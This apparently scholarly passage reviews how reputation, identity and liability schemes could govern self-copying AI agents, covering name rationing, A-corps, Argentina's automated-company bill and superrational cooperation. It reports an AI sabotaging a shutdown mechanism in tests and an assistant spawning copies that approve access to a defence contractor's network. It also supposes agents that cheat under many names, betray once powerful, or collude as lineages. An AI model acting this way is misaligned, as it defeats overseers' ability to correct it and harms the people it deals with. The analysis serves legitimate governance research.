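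The second model uses shared records. In each meeting, one player can give up c to give the other b. "Discriminators" help anyone whose last recorded act was to help, and they help strangers with probability p. They know each other's records only some of the time, and whitewashers are always strangers. If half of each type start with a good record, discriminators can win only if p is below one half, and often p must be much lower. Suppose b is 10, c is 2, discriminators know each other's records half the time, and nearly everyone is a discriminator. Feldman and Chuang's formula gives a limit for p of about 0.27 if players meet for two rounds on average, and about 0.16 if they meet for ten. Longer lives help whitewashers here but hurt ordinary defectors, who lose their good records over time.

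Discriminators who never help strangers always win, but once the whitewashers have gone, the average payoff per round is only p(b − c)/2. With p at 0.16, this is about 0.6, compared with 4 under full cooperation.

This is far worse than the 5% loss in Friedman and Resnick's model, mainly because of details of the set-up. Players in the second model get a bad mark whenever they refuse to help, even if they refuse a stranger or a known defector, so honest players get bad reputations for being cautious. Friedman and Resnick's veterans keep their good standing when they collect dues. If discriminators could refuse strangers without a bad mark, they would help in about 58% of meetings at the same p, instead of 16%. The rest of the loss occurs because half of the records are unknown, so discriminators keep treating each other as strangers, whereas Friedman and Resnick's players are strangers only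 once. The threshold of one half also depends on the set-up. If everyone starts with a good record, discriminators can win at a higher p, and if everyone starts with a bad one, whitewashers always win.

### Relationships that start slowly

The dues described so far depend on shared records. *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* (Ghosh and Ray, 2023) reviews research on settings where nobody knows a new partner's past, and either partner can leave at any time and easily find another. Only the relationship itself can then deter cheating, and to do so it has to be worth more later than at the start.

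Let g be what a player could gain by cheating a partner who fully trusts them, and let δ, a number below 1, be the weight the player gives to the next round compared with this one. A cheat gains g now and has to start again with someone else in the next round. Cheating is therefore unattractive only if each fresh start reduces the player's payoff by at least g/δ. With g = 1 and δ = 0.9, that minimum is about 1.1, the same as the gap between veterans and newcomers that Friedman and Resnick require when a is 0.1. New partners can give up this amount by not cooperating for the first few rounds, then cooperating a little, and then fully. They can also give it up through expensive gifts, such as engagement rings and lavish business dinners, as long as the gifts are worth less to the recipient than they cost the giver.

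When shared records exist, Friedman and Resnick's dues lead to smaller losses than a slow start does. Newcomers lose to veterans and later collect from other newcomers, leaving a net loss of about 0.5 over a whole stay when a is 0.1. In a slow start, nobody else receives what the two partners lose.

Slow starts also have a weakness, which is that new partners are tempted to skip them. If everyone else makes new partners wait, two people who have just met can trust each other at once, because each would still face a slow start elsewhere if they cheated. But if every pair did this, no slow starts would remain and cheating would be worthwhile again. In *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships* (Kranton 1996), the temptation disappears if new partners are unsure enough how much the other cares about the future. Ghosh and Ray reach the same conclusion by assuming that some people are short-sighted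 and always cheat. Each pair then starts small to protect itself, which keeps starting over unattractive for everyone. Lenders in one district of Pakistan, for example, gave new clients a small "testing loan" first.

Credit markets with pseudonyms work similarly. *Credit and Anonymity* (Schneider and Taudien, 2024) models borrowers who can open new accounts for free. Accounts that repay get higher credit limits, and accounts that default get no more credit. This works only if lenders restrict credit. If they lent each account as much as its owner would be willing to repay, a new account would be worth as much as an old one, so nobody would mind losing an account, and lending would fall to zero. The burden falls on young borrowers, because lenders cannot tell them apart from old ones who have defaulted.

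Two agents that could verify each other's code and goals might see at once that neither was short-sighted. Without that uncertainty, they would have no reason of their own to start small. If most pairs could verify each other this way, an agent would lose little by starting again with a new partner, and one whose goals later changed could cheat one partner after another. Slow starts do cope well with large numbers of copies, however, because a partner's trust rests only on what it has seen for itself, so a controller has to earn it separately in every relationship.

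### Large temptations and many names

All the figures for dues are based on a gain of 1 from cheating. Suppose a veteran occasionally has the chance to gain 50. When a is 0.1, even a player who is permanently expelled loses only about 9, because there is a 0.9 chance of staying on and the average further stay is ten rounds. Neither dues nor permanent names would deter the veteran from cheating. When a is 0.01, an expelled player loses 99, so permanent names are enough. Dues could also work, but newcomers would have to pay them in every meeting with a veteran for their first 35 rounds. About 30% of the population would be paying at any time, and welfare would fall from 0.995 to about 0.79. Newcomers would also have to be kept out of deals worth 50, since they would have little to lose.

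In real markets, the temptation to cheat grows with an agent's reputation. *Tempting the Agent* describes reputation as a kind of capital with two parts, the rating and the length of the record behind it. Both bring in more business, which increases the sum an agent could take in one betrayal. Fixed dues will therefore tend to be too high for small traders and too low for large ones. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of a public registry for AI agents, found that changing an agent's score costs far less than the payments the score protects. It recommends that the cost rise with the value at stake.

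Friedman and Resnick also assume that players do not know when they will leave. People who do know behave worse towards the end. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that negative feedback about eBay sellers rises by 44% before they exit. An operator who plans to retire an agent knows the exact date. One remedy, from a model by Tadelis that Friedman and Resnick mention, is to let people secretly sell their names when they leave. This gives them a reason to keep a good reputation to the end, but the buyer's customers would then be relying on somebody else's record.

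Copying creates a further difficulty, as an example shows. Suppose a newcomer to a market has to work at a loss of 1 a day for 30 days. After that it earns 2 a day, and on any day it can cheat a client for 50 and lose its reputation. An operator with one agent could build a reputation, cheat on the 31st day and start again as a newcomer. This earns 50 − 30 = 20 every 31 days, while a trusted agent that stays honest earns 62 in the same time. Honesty is more profitable, but only because cheating means giving up that 62, since the newcomer's loss of 30 is smaller than the 50 gained by cheating.

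If the operator runs 100 copies under 100 names and there is enough honest work for all of them, each name is still worth more if it stays honest, so dues deter cheating as before. But if there is only enough well-paid work for one, the operator can keep one name honest and earn 62 with it, while the other 99 pay their dues and then cheat. Those 99 should find loss-making work easily, since they undercut everybody else. Each brings in 20 every 31 days, or 1,980 in all, and with staggered starting dates the operator can cheat about three clients a day. This stops being profitable only if running a copy costs more than about 0.65 a day or if dues exceed 50 per name, and honest newcomers would have to pay those dues too.

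Friedman and Resnick's scheme has the same gap. When a is 0.1, a player with one name who returns as a newcomer ends up about 1.1 worse off than a veteran, mostly because it misses good income while it pays dues. A controller that can play an extra game on the side can keep earning that income while it prepares a spare veteran name, then switch to the spare after cheating. Preparing the spare loses it only about 0.05, the average newcomer's loss in the first round, plus the cost of running the copy.

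Schneider and Taudien's results depend on the same assumption. Their borrowers could build up a second account but never want to, because finding a lender takes time and every loan on the second account is a missed chance to use the first. Schneider and Taudien prove this only for borrowers with at most two accounts in good standing. A borrower that could send out a copy for each account would not miss those chances. They also discuss a rule by Wang and Li under which an account loses its standing if it is idle for one period. This rule exposes spare accounts if every borrower trades in every period, but in Schneider and Taudien's model an account may be idle because its borrower couldn't find a lender. Copies could get round the rule anyway by making small trades to keep every account active.

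People may have some natural incentive to use one name. Brennan and Pettit (2004), in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, argue that good reputations in different fields strengthen each other, so someone known as both a fine surgeon and a generous friend gains more than the two reputations would bring separately. Anyone who splits them between names loses this "compounding effect". But this is weak protection against people using several names, since bad reputations compound too, which is a reason to keep risky business under a separate name, and Brennan and Pettit note that Voltaire used at least 176 pseudonyms and Stendhal as many as 200.

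### Charging for names or rationing them

An entry fee is a form of dues that everyone pays in money. It has an advantage over mistreating newcomers because money changes hands and nothing is wasted. If the organisers share out the fees among existing players, an average player gets back what they paid. In Schneider and Taudien's model, the best system that returns fees to borrowers allows larger loans at every reputation level than the best system with free accounts. A fee applies to each name, so a controller with 100 names pays it 100 times, whatever its copies are doing.

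Entry fees run into trouble because people differ. Those who plan a short visit will not get their money back, and others may stay only to collect their share. Differences in wealth cause a bigger problem. Suppose that a is 0.1 and that rich players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones do. A cheat has a 0.9 chance of staying on and having to pay for a new name, so a fee F deters the rich only if 0.9 × 0.01 × F is at least 1, which makes F at least 111. But taking part is worth only 10 to a poor player, who will not pay 111. A fee of 10 is the most the poor would pay, and a rich cheat would feel it as a loss of only 0.1. Any fee in between excludes the poor without deterring the rich. For this reason *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* rejects entry fees and proposes that an existing member or an institution vouch for each newcomer.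 Members who vouch put some of their own reputation at risk and can do so only a few times a year. Newcomers then go through a probation in which they cannot vouch for others and can stake only small amounts, so that a new identity is worth less than a damaged old one.

A deposit avoids some of the problems of a fee because honest players get their money back. In the market that Lei and colleagues simulate, a seller can back a claim about quality with a deposit, and a buyer who shows that the claim was false receives the deposit minus a fixed charge for the challenge. If the deposit exceeds the gain from lying, the number of names a seller holds no longer matters. However, someone has to judge whether the claim was false, and Friedman and Resnick preferred fees because they require no judge. Deposits also tie up capital. *Tempting the Agent* points out that larger stakes discourage betrayal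 but make honest work more expensive.

Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is to ration names. A trusted intermediary would give each person one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for each arena, such as a group of related forums or an auction site. People could still use ordinary names, but everyone would defect against anyone who did, so in equilibrium nobody would. The rule that works for permanent names then works again, newcomers don't have to pay, and differences in wealth do no harm.

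The intermediary does not need to know who is behind which name. Friedman and Resnick explain the method with an envelope and carbon paper. Ada signs the outside of an empty envelope with her real name, then seals inside it a sheet with her new name and a piece of carbon paper. The intermediary checks that she has not applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon copies the signature onto the sheet. Ada should wait a while before showing the signed sheet to others, or the intermediary could guess her new name from the timing. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature does the same thing electronically.

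Two difficulties remain even among humans. Someone can get extra certificates by borrowing other people's real identities, although most people would be reluctant to lend theirs. Somebody also has to decide how much each arena covers. A single arena for the whole internet would make a bad record hard to escape, but it would also link what a person writes in an Alcoholics Anonymous group to everything else they do online.

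If agents can copy themselves, the scheme must also define who counts as one person, because rationing certificates would achieve nothing if every copy could apply for its own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying each agent to a verified human principal, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same principal. The ration would then apply to the principal, however many copies they run.

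## The case for holding owners, firms and lineages to account

Rationing names by principal works only if others can tell which principal is behind an agent. The third view of reputation, which attaches records to owners, firms or lineages, has the same requirement. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal version of this view, starting from a court's need to determine which AI caused an accident.

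### Thin and thick identity

In their opening story, a householder lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and bring in a swarm of cheap open-source agents. One of the agents approves a connection through a defence contractor's network. When the FBI calls three months later, the cheap agents no longer exist and nobody admits to running the one that gave the approval.

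Thin identity connects an AI's act to a human who can answer for it, much as banks check who their customers are to prevent money laundering. Thick identity picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches whatever made the decision.

Arbel and colleagues think the law needs to hold both owners and AI agents to account. An owner may be abroad, bankrupt or dead, or may have taken every reasonable precaution. If the law could punish only Walmart for an employee's killing spree, it would do little to deter the employee, the one person who could easily have prevented it. They think AI agents are similar, because agents pursue goals that their users don't fully know, and constant supervision would cancel the benefit of delegating. On their view, a penalty works if it makes the agent's goal harder to reach and the agent adjusts its plans in response.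 They do not claim that agents are conscious or fear punishment.

Thick identity is difficult because the right unit to hold accountable depends on what the agents want. Suppose Betty misbehaves and her identical twin Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna does not deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either succeeds, both benefit from the confusion, and Anna may confess to Betty's offences or give Betty her savings before a court can seize them. A court should therefore punish only Betty if the twins are indifferent to each other, and both twins if they share a goal.

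Arbel and colleagues suggest that some AI models care whether their copies survive. They cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt warned them that they were the only copy and would never run again. This evidence is weak because the words "never run again" might have had the same effect on a model with no interest in its copies.

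### A company that AIs run

One proposed solution is the A-corp (algorithmic corporation), a company that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public register would list its owners and the cryptographic keys that its agents use. An AI manager would hold the master key and could issue limited permissions, so that one copy might be allowed only to read network settings while another could spend up to $100. A bank or supplier could check a permission against the register in milliseconds, without knowing how many agents were involved or whether today's agent was the same as yesterday's. Anything an agent signed with a valid key would count as the company's act, and the company could not plead that a subordinate had exceeded its instructions.

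This supplies thin identity fairly directly, because every signed act can be traced through the permissions to a company and its owners. Owners would normally risk only what they had invested, but courts could pursue their other property if they had left the company short of money or used it as a cover for fraud.

Thick identity is supposed to emerge without anyone inspecting an AI's goals. AIs need money and computing power to achieve anything, and A-corps would hold both. A manager controlling these resources would give broad powers only to agents that shared its goals, because any other agent might spend the money on something else or commit an offence the company would have to pay for. Managers would sometimes choose badly, but companies whose agents pursued conflicting goals would waste their assets and fail. The survivors would behave like single agents with stable goals. They would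 also respond to fines and damages, because these would reduce what they could do.

Suppose a manager is instructed to book a flight to Istanbul, and its copy is instructed to book one to Copenhagen. The manager can let the copy research taxis to the airport and give it more authority if it proves reliable. Even an agent with very different goals can do useful work in return for some of the company's computing time. Exact copies are easier to trust if they want users to get help, whoever provides it. But a manager that wants to provide the help itself should keep the master key, because each copy would want the resources for its own efforts.

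### Weak points in the mechanism

AIs' need for resources gives the law less leverage than Arbel and colleagues suggest. Confiscation deters an agent only if it will need the resources later. An agent with a single task, such as moving a sum of money by Friday, has nothing to lose after it succeeds. The assets also ultimately belong to the human owner, who can pay them out as dividends and close the company. Arbel and colleagues admit this in a footnote and suggest that owners might let AIs spend part of the money on the AIs' own goals, as a kind of salary. Otherwise, a fine could hurt the owner but leave a disloyal AI no worse off.

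A careful manager has to identify its own goals and recognise the same goals in others. Arbel and colleagues cite early evidence that models can report on some of their internal states, but they concede that this ability would give a Claude model no special insight into a GPT model. Copies with different instructions or memories may also develop different goals.

Selection, which is meant to correct the managers' mistakes, removes companies that lose money, and these need not be the ones that behave badly. A company whose agents all want to defraud its customers, and hide it well, is coherent and may prosper. Selection favours lawful conduct only if courts catch offenders often enough. Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual methods of monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act at unprecedented speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. Selection also takes time, and human firms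 often survive for years with departments that work against each other.

The scheme also moves whitewashing from accounts to companies. If forming an A-corp is cheap, an owner can let one take the blame for a fraud and open another. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to prevent companies from multiplying, noting that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers, but AT&T is not trying to escape a record. The register of owners would be better protection, because customers could look up what had happened to an owner's earlier companies. Yet Arbel and colleagues also say that an A-corp's credentials need not reveal its owner to customers in ordinary business, much as a card payment leaves the cardholder's identity with the bank. If customers do not check the register, the owner's record will help investigators but not people choosing a partner.

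Arbel and colleagues do not expect customers' caution to be enough either. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with whoever runs it. Some customers prefer anonymous sellers because they are buying something illegal, and others would rather not look closely at the seller. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require AI agents to act through A-corps, at least in fields such as finance and health care, and to penalise businesses that fail to check credentials.

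One objection they discuss is that an AI might behave well until it was powerful enough to betray everyone, and that an A-corp would help it become powerful. They reply that the law can seize an A-corp's assets, which are visible, that an AI with a lawful way to acquire resources has less reason to rebel, and that other A-corps would help to stop a rebel because they profit from trade. These replies are reasonable for small betrayals. In a large one, the state can seize the assets only while it is stronger than the company, and a rich company can gain more from a single betrayal as well as lose more. Other A-corps might not help if most of them ran on the same model, because whatever turned one of them might turn many at once.

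### When a group shares one reputation

A record can also attach to a whole group. People trust or avoid a car brand without knowing who built their car. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) explains how this affects each member's conduct. In the model, which the working-paper version (Tirole, 1993) sets out in detail, employers hire agents either for a valuable job that requires trust or for a safer job that pays less. Some agents never cheat, some always do, and the rest, the opportunists, cheat if it pays. An employer knows how common each type is but may not learn that a particular agent has cheated before. It then has to judge the agent by the group.

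Let G be the gain from cheating once, L the difference in pay between the trusted job and the safer one, x the probability that an employer learns of past cheating, and δ the weight an agent gives to the next round, allowing for the chance of leaving. If one offence is as easy to discover as many (a simplification), an opportunist in a trusted group stays honest when

G < δxL.

With G = 2, L = 10, x = 0.3 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 2.7 and honesty is the better choice. If employers never learn about individual conduct, x is zero and no opportunist has a reason to protect the group's reputation. If they always learn about it, the group's reputation does not matter. Collective reputation therefore has an effect only when individual records are partly visible.

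Employers offer everyone in a distrusted group the safer job, so opportunists gain nothing from a clean record and cheat. The same population can therefore be stable with its opportunists either honest or cheating. Suppose 40% of agents never cheat, 10% always do and 50% are opportunists, and employers offer the trusted job only to agents who are at least 65% likely to behave. An agent with no known offence is about 93% likely to behave if the opportunists are honest, but less than 50% likely if they cheat.

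One bad episode can push a group from trust into lasting distrust. Suppose an unusually large temptation leads every opportunist to cheat in the same round. Their records are tainted, so they go on cheating. If 5% of agents are replaced each round, employers will not trust the group again until round 8, even if every opportunist who arrives after the episode behaves well. A newcomer in round 1 who cheats gains 2 a round from the start but loses an average of 3 a round only from round 8. The gain is worth 20 in present value and the loss about 14, so the newcomer cheats. The next newcomers face the same choice, and trust never returns. Tirole describes these newcomers as suffering for the original sin of their elders. A brief crackdown does not repair the damage in this model, because trust returns only after a minimum number of honest rounds.

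Each opportunist here considers only its own losses, although its cheating makes employers suspicious of everyone. The temptation to free-ride grows with the size of the group. Suppose a fraud gains one member of a group of 1,000 an income of 50 and lowers every member's future income by 0.1. The group loses 100 in total, but the cheat loses only 0.1. An agent that cares only about its own income will cheat unless it faces an individual penalty.

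If the 1,000 members are instead copies that share a goal, each copy counts the whole loss of 100 against the gain of 50 and stays honest. Judging the copies together then works better than judging them separately. However, a shared goal also makes it easier for them to cheat together. If their good name is worth 60 per copy and every copy can take 70 at the same moment, the lineage gains 70,000 by cheating and loses 60,000. A single agent with a permanent name would also cheat in this situation, but it would have one victim instead of 1,000.

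In practice, many operators run copies of the same model for different purposes. An operator who uses a model for fraud keeps the proceeds, while everyone who uses that model is trusted less. The operators are in the position of Tirole's opportunists, even if the copies are identical. Tirole notes that a car maker protects its brand by firing careless workers, whom car buyers cannot identify. A developer that hosts its own model can similarly cut off operators who misuse it, but one that has published the model's weights cannot, so an open model's reputation is harder to protect. In either case, customers who judge a family as a whole will sometimes avoid honest operators, and they may distrust a new version because of an old one's record.

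### Delegation without a responsible human

Tracing an act to an owner becomes harder when agents hire other agents. In an A-corp, each permission would record who had granted it, so an investigator could follow the chain of permissions back to an owner. But the chain breaks wherever an agent acts without credentials or uses stolen ones. It may also end with an owner who is only a front for somebody else.

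In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood for AI is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that enforcement matters more. For two thousand years the law has treated some non-humans as persons, including Roman associations, companies, Hindu idols and rivers, but always through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. Her proposal centres on cases where no such human is behind an AI agent, which can act in the world even without legal status.

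Rajagopalan distinguishes three cases: one firm builds and runs the agent, the developer and operator are different but known, or nobody can identify either. She tests each against agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability. All five need someone to hold responsible, so they fail in the third case. Legal personhood alone would give the agent a name, but it wouldn't provide a representative, assets or a way to stop the agent. She proposes six requirements, drawn from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and trucking companies: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability throughout the agent's life, and a power to suspend it.

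This is a strong argument against bare personhood, but Arbel and colleagues propose more than that. Their A-corp has a register, known owners and assets, and it overlaps with most of Rajagopalan's list. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can take apart, for instance to create an "individual" that others can sanction. Arbel and colleagues mainly disagree with Rajagopalan about who should feel the penalty. They want the AI to respond to it, while Rajagopalan wants it to reach a human at the end of the chain. Penalizing a human is safer where someone can supervise the agent, since the effect does not depend on what the AI wants.

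Requiring financial responsibility could also make reputation matter again through insurance. If an operator has to insure its agents, the insurer will want to know about the operator's past claims and can charge more or refuse cover. The operator then keeps its record when it replaces one agent with another. Neither proposal does much about an agent that runs outside the system on stolen computing power, except make it harder for that agent to do business.

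### Argentina's bill on automated companies

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 that would allow companies run entirely by AI. President Javier Milei defended it in the *Financial Times*, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Under Article 14, such a company would have to state in its charter that it is automated and put "Automatizada" in its name. It would be liable with its own assets for harm done by its agents. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel and colleagues welcome the liability rule but say that victims could not use it, because the bill has no register of keys and does not require owners to disclose themselves. Without these, a victim may be unable to find out whose agent did the harm.

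The bill, part of a reform that would replace a 1972 companies law, met resistance in the Senate. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports objections about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs. On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person after all. According to *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (iProfesional, 2026), the final wording was still open and the full Senate would not debate the bill before the second week of September. It was still a bill in early October, according to *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (Abel, 2026).

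Bullrich spoke of physical, human control, but also said that the company's management should include at least one legal person competent to supervise automated systems. In law, a company is a legal person. If another company can fill the role, the chain of responsibility may lead from one company to the next without reaching a human, unless the law requires one at the end.

### When a few lineages replace many partners

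Arbel and colleagues also consider the objection that A-corps might come to own much of the economy. They reply that the profits of automation might otherwise go to a few AI developers, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could also limit the size of A-corps or require developers to train models in varied ways, so that AIs do not all have the same goals. They do not discuss how concentrated ownership would affect fairness between partners, but an answer can be inferred from the bargaining theory of Baumard and colleagues.

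In that theory, Ada can refuse a poor share because somebody else will offer her a better one. Suppose that a thousand agents could work with her on a job worth 10. If each has a different owner and the owners compete for work, an agent that keeps 8 will lose her to one that keeps 7, which will lose her to one that keeps 6. If all of them are copies with a single shared goal, none gains by outbidding another, and all of them may make her the same offer, even without a secret agreement. Ada's protection depends on the number of independent controllers, however many agents each one runs.

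A few independent lineages may not protect her much better. In a textbook model of price competition, k sellers divide the market equally at a high price. A seller that undercuts the others takes the whole market for one round, and after that competition removes everyone's profit. Undercutting does not pay if the weight δ that sellers give to the next round is at least 1 − 1/k. With three lineages, δ has to be only 0.67, so moderately patient sellers can keep the price high. With a thousand independent firms, it would have to be 0.999. Real markets are more complicated, but having fewer independent sellers should still make high prices easier to sustain.

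The mechanism that makes A-corps coherent could also reduce the number of partners to choose from. Ronald Coase argued that a firm grows until organising more work internally is harder than buying it on the market. If copies with a shared goal can trust each other with the master key, internal organisation becomes easier, and a firm can grow much larger before outside suppliers are the better choice.

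Exclusion would also become one-sided. A person who shuns one of three lineages gives up perhaps a third of their possible partners, while the lineage loses one customer among millions. If a lineage shuns a person, every copy can refuse them on the same day. That person would be in the same position as the notorious Chenchu man, except that the lineage might have shunned them for no good reason.

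Redistribution would only partly restore the balance. A basic income would make people less desperate, which should help them hold out for better terms. But they would receive it whether or not they accepted a deal, so it would not raise the minimum they would accept the way a rival offer does. Limits on company size would help more directly, if regulators counted companies under the same control as one.

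Even if most agents run on a few models, many different parties can control them. A shop and its customer can use the same model and still bargain for opposing goals. Ada would have fewer choices if developers ran more of these businesses themselves, or if the copies began to put a shared goal ahead of what their separate operators wanted.

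## The case that copies with one goal need no norms

Copies that put a shared goal ahead of everything else might have nothing to bargain over among themselves, though they would have great bargaining power against outsiders. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour such groups among brain emulations, which are hypothetical programs that reproduce a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument to AI programs and compared such groups to insect colonies and the cells of a body.

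### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its aims. This readiness is useful because computing power is limited and deleting one copy makes room for another. People work much better when rested and interested than when tired or bored, so an operator could save an emulation at its best moment, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy once the job was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so. Emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape rather than accept deletion.

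Training could bring larger gains. The group could try different teaching methods on thousands of copies, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could also experiment with changes to the software, although most of these would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill.

The same methods could produce copies with trustworthy motives. Every copy begins with the loyalties of the saved state it came from. Examiners could put some copies through psychological tests and staged temptations, inspect their software, and then run any number of fresh copies from a state that had passed. No employer can do this with a human worker, who remembers the tests and cannot be restarted from an earlier state. Experience might still change a copy's values, so each copy would agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by a fresh one.

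People could accept such an arrangement for several reasons. Some agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that psychological continuity is what matters, even if identity is lost. They might think that being replaced by a copy from the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of a party. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might care more about a cause than about their own survival, as some soldiers do.

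Even an original that cared only about its own future selves would want its copies to care about each other. Suppose A is about to split into B and C and cares equally about both. If B and C were selfish, B would accept a gain of 2 that lowered C's payoff by 5, which A would count as a loss of 3. A is therefore better off if B and C value each other's payoffs as much as their own. A should arrange this before the copying, because a selfish B would prefer that C care about B while B stayed selfish.

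Shulman expects people to keep making emulations until wages fall to the price of the hardware the emulations run on. A lineage with even a modest advantage could then outbid the others for computers, and a country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them. This argument is about which lineages would grow, and it assumes that testing and replacing copies is cheap. Robin Hanson objects in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values can be expensive to maintain and don't guarantee good coordination.

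### One table, two readings

Identical copies can still have opposed interests. Suppose two copies of a trading agent each manage an account for the same owner. Each can cooperate or defect, and their choices add the following amounts to the two accounts. The amounts are the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985).

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
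| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If each copy wants its own account to grow, A does better by defecting whatever B does, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1.

If both copies want the owner's total to grow, each adds up the two numbers in a cell of the payoff matrix. Cooperating then produces a total of 6 instead of 5 if the other copy cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if it defects. The copies no longer face a dilemma, and neither has to trust the other or predict what it will do.

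A shared goal also removes the motive to lie. Two copies that both want a patient to recover may disagree about which drug will work, but neither gains by hiding evidence from the other.

Copies that share one goal may still need to coordinate. Hofstadter describes a game, invented by his friend Bob Wolf, in which twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes the button gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Twenty copies that wanted the largest total would do best if they all held back, which would earn them $20,000. But a copy that expected another to push should push too, because that would add $100 to the total. The copies can solve this problem by agreeing beforehand that nobody will push. They don't have to enforce the agreement the way they would a norm, because no copy would gain by breaking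 it.

### Selfish copies and the twin prisoner's dilemma

Selfish copies have a conflict of interest, but Hofstadter's reasoning suggests that they might cooperate because they think alike. Two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, even if they have never met. Similarly, if reason alone determines the answer to a prisoner's dilemma, all rational players will reach the same answer. Either both cooperate or both defect, and each player prefers the payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation to the payoff of 1 for mutual defection. Hofstadter calls players "superrational" if they are rational, expect each other to be rational, expect each other to expect this, and so on.

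This doesn't require one player to influence another. A child who notices a mistake and changes 49 to 39 doesn't alter the other children's answers, but now has reason to change their own guess about what the others wrote.

Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends, with real money from *Scientific American*. Each made a single choice to play against all nineteen others. If everyone had cooperated, each would have received $57, and if everyone had defected, $19. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. Even some of the cooperators did not use Hofstadter's argument. One tossed a coin, and another did not want an international journal to name him as a defector.

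One of the defectors, Scott Buresh, came close to the argument. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that the others were like him, and predicted six or seven cooperators. He then treated that number as fixed and defected, since defecting would earn him about three times as much. He used his own inclination as evidence of what the others would do, but not his final choice. Friends are much less alike than copies, so this is weak evidence about copies, but it does suggest that people can recognise that they are alike without cooperating because of it.

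Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, connected this disagreement to an older puzzle. In Newcomb's problem, you receive a closed box and can also take a visible $1,000. The box contains $1 million only if a reliable predictor foresaw that you would leave the $1,000. Lewis imagined two prisoners who can each take or leave $1,000, and who each get $1 million only if the other leaves theirs. Each prisoner's choice then predicts the other's, and the more alike they are, the better the prediction.

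Evidential decision theorists choose the act that they would be happiest to learn they had chosen. Let q be the probability that your twin chooses as you do. The expected payoffs are

leave the thousand: q × 1,000,000

take the thousand: 1,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000,000

and leaving it is better if q is above 0.5005. An evidential reasoner will therefore cooperate with a very poor replica, provided that the replica's choice matches theirs slightly more often than a coin toss would.

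Causal decision theorists judge an act only by what it causes. Your choice doesn't affect whether your twin leaves their $1,000, so taking yours makes you $1,000 richer whatever your twin does. Lewis held this view and would have taken the money even if the other prisoner were a perfect replica of him.

*Can you control the past* (Carlsmith 2021) argues against Lewis's view with the example of two identical, deterministic AI programs in distant rooms with identical inputs. Each wants money only for itself, and can either take $1,000 or send the other $1 million. A causal reasoner who is 99% sure that its twin will defect expects $10,000 from cooperating and $11,000 from defecting. But the programs always make the same choice, so one that cooperates will get $1 million and one that defects will get $1,000. Leslie (1991) makes a similar point about someone with an exact double in another half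 of the universe, who can "quasi-cause" a bird's death there by throwing a stone in the right way here.

A common defence of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that the predictor rewards irrational people. Carlsmith answers that nobody in the twin case is handing out such rewards. One reader of the essay raised a better objection. If both programs defect, they were always going to, so "if you had cooperated" describes something impossible, from which any conclusion follows. However, a program that is still deciding doesn't know which choice is impossible, so it still needs some way to compare them. In a 2020 survey of philosophers cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% would take both boxes and 31.2% would take only the closed box.

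This kind of cooperation depends on similar reasoning, whereas cooperation for a shared goal depends on similar values. Carlsmith would cooperate even with a twin whose values had changed during the copying, as long as their choices remained closely enough correlated. Two forks that still want the same thing can work together even after they no longer reason alike. Small differences can weaken the correlation between twins' choices. For example, if one twin sees a light indicating that the other has already chosen, it may begin to think that it might as well defect.

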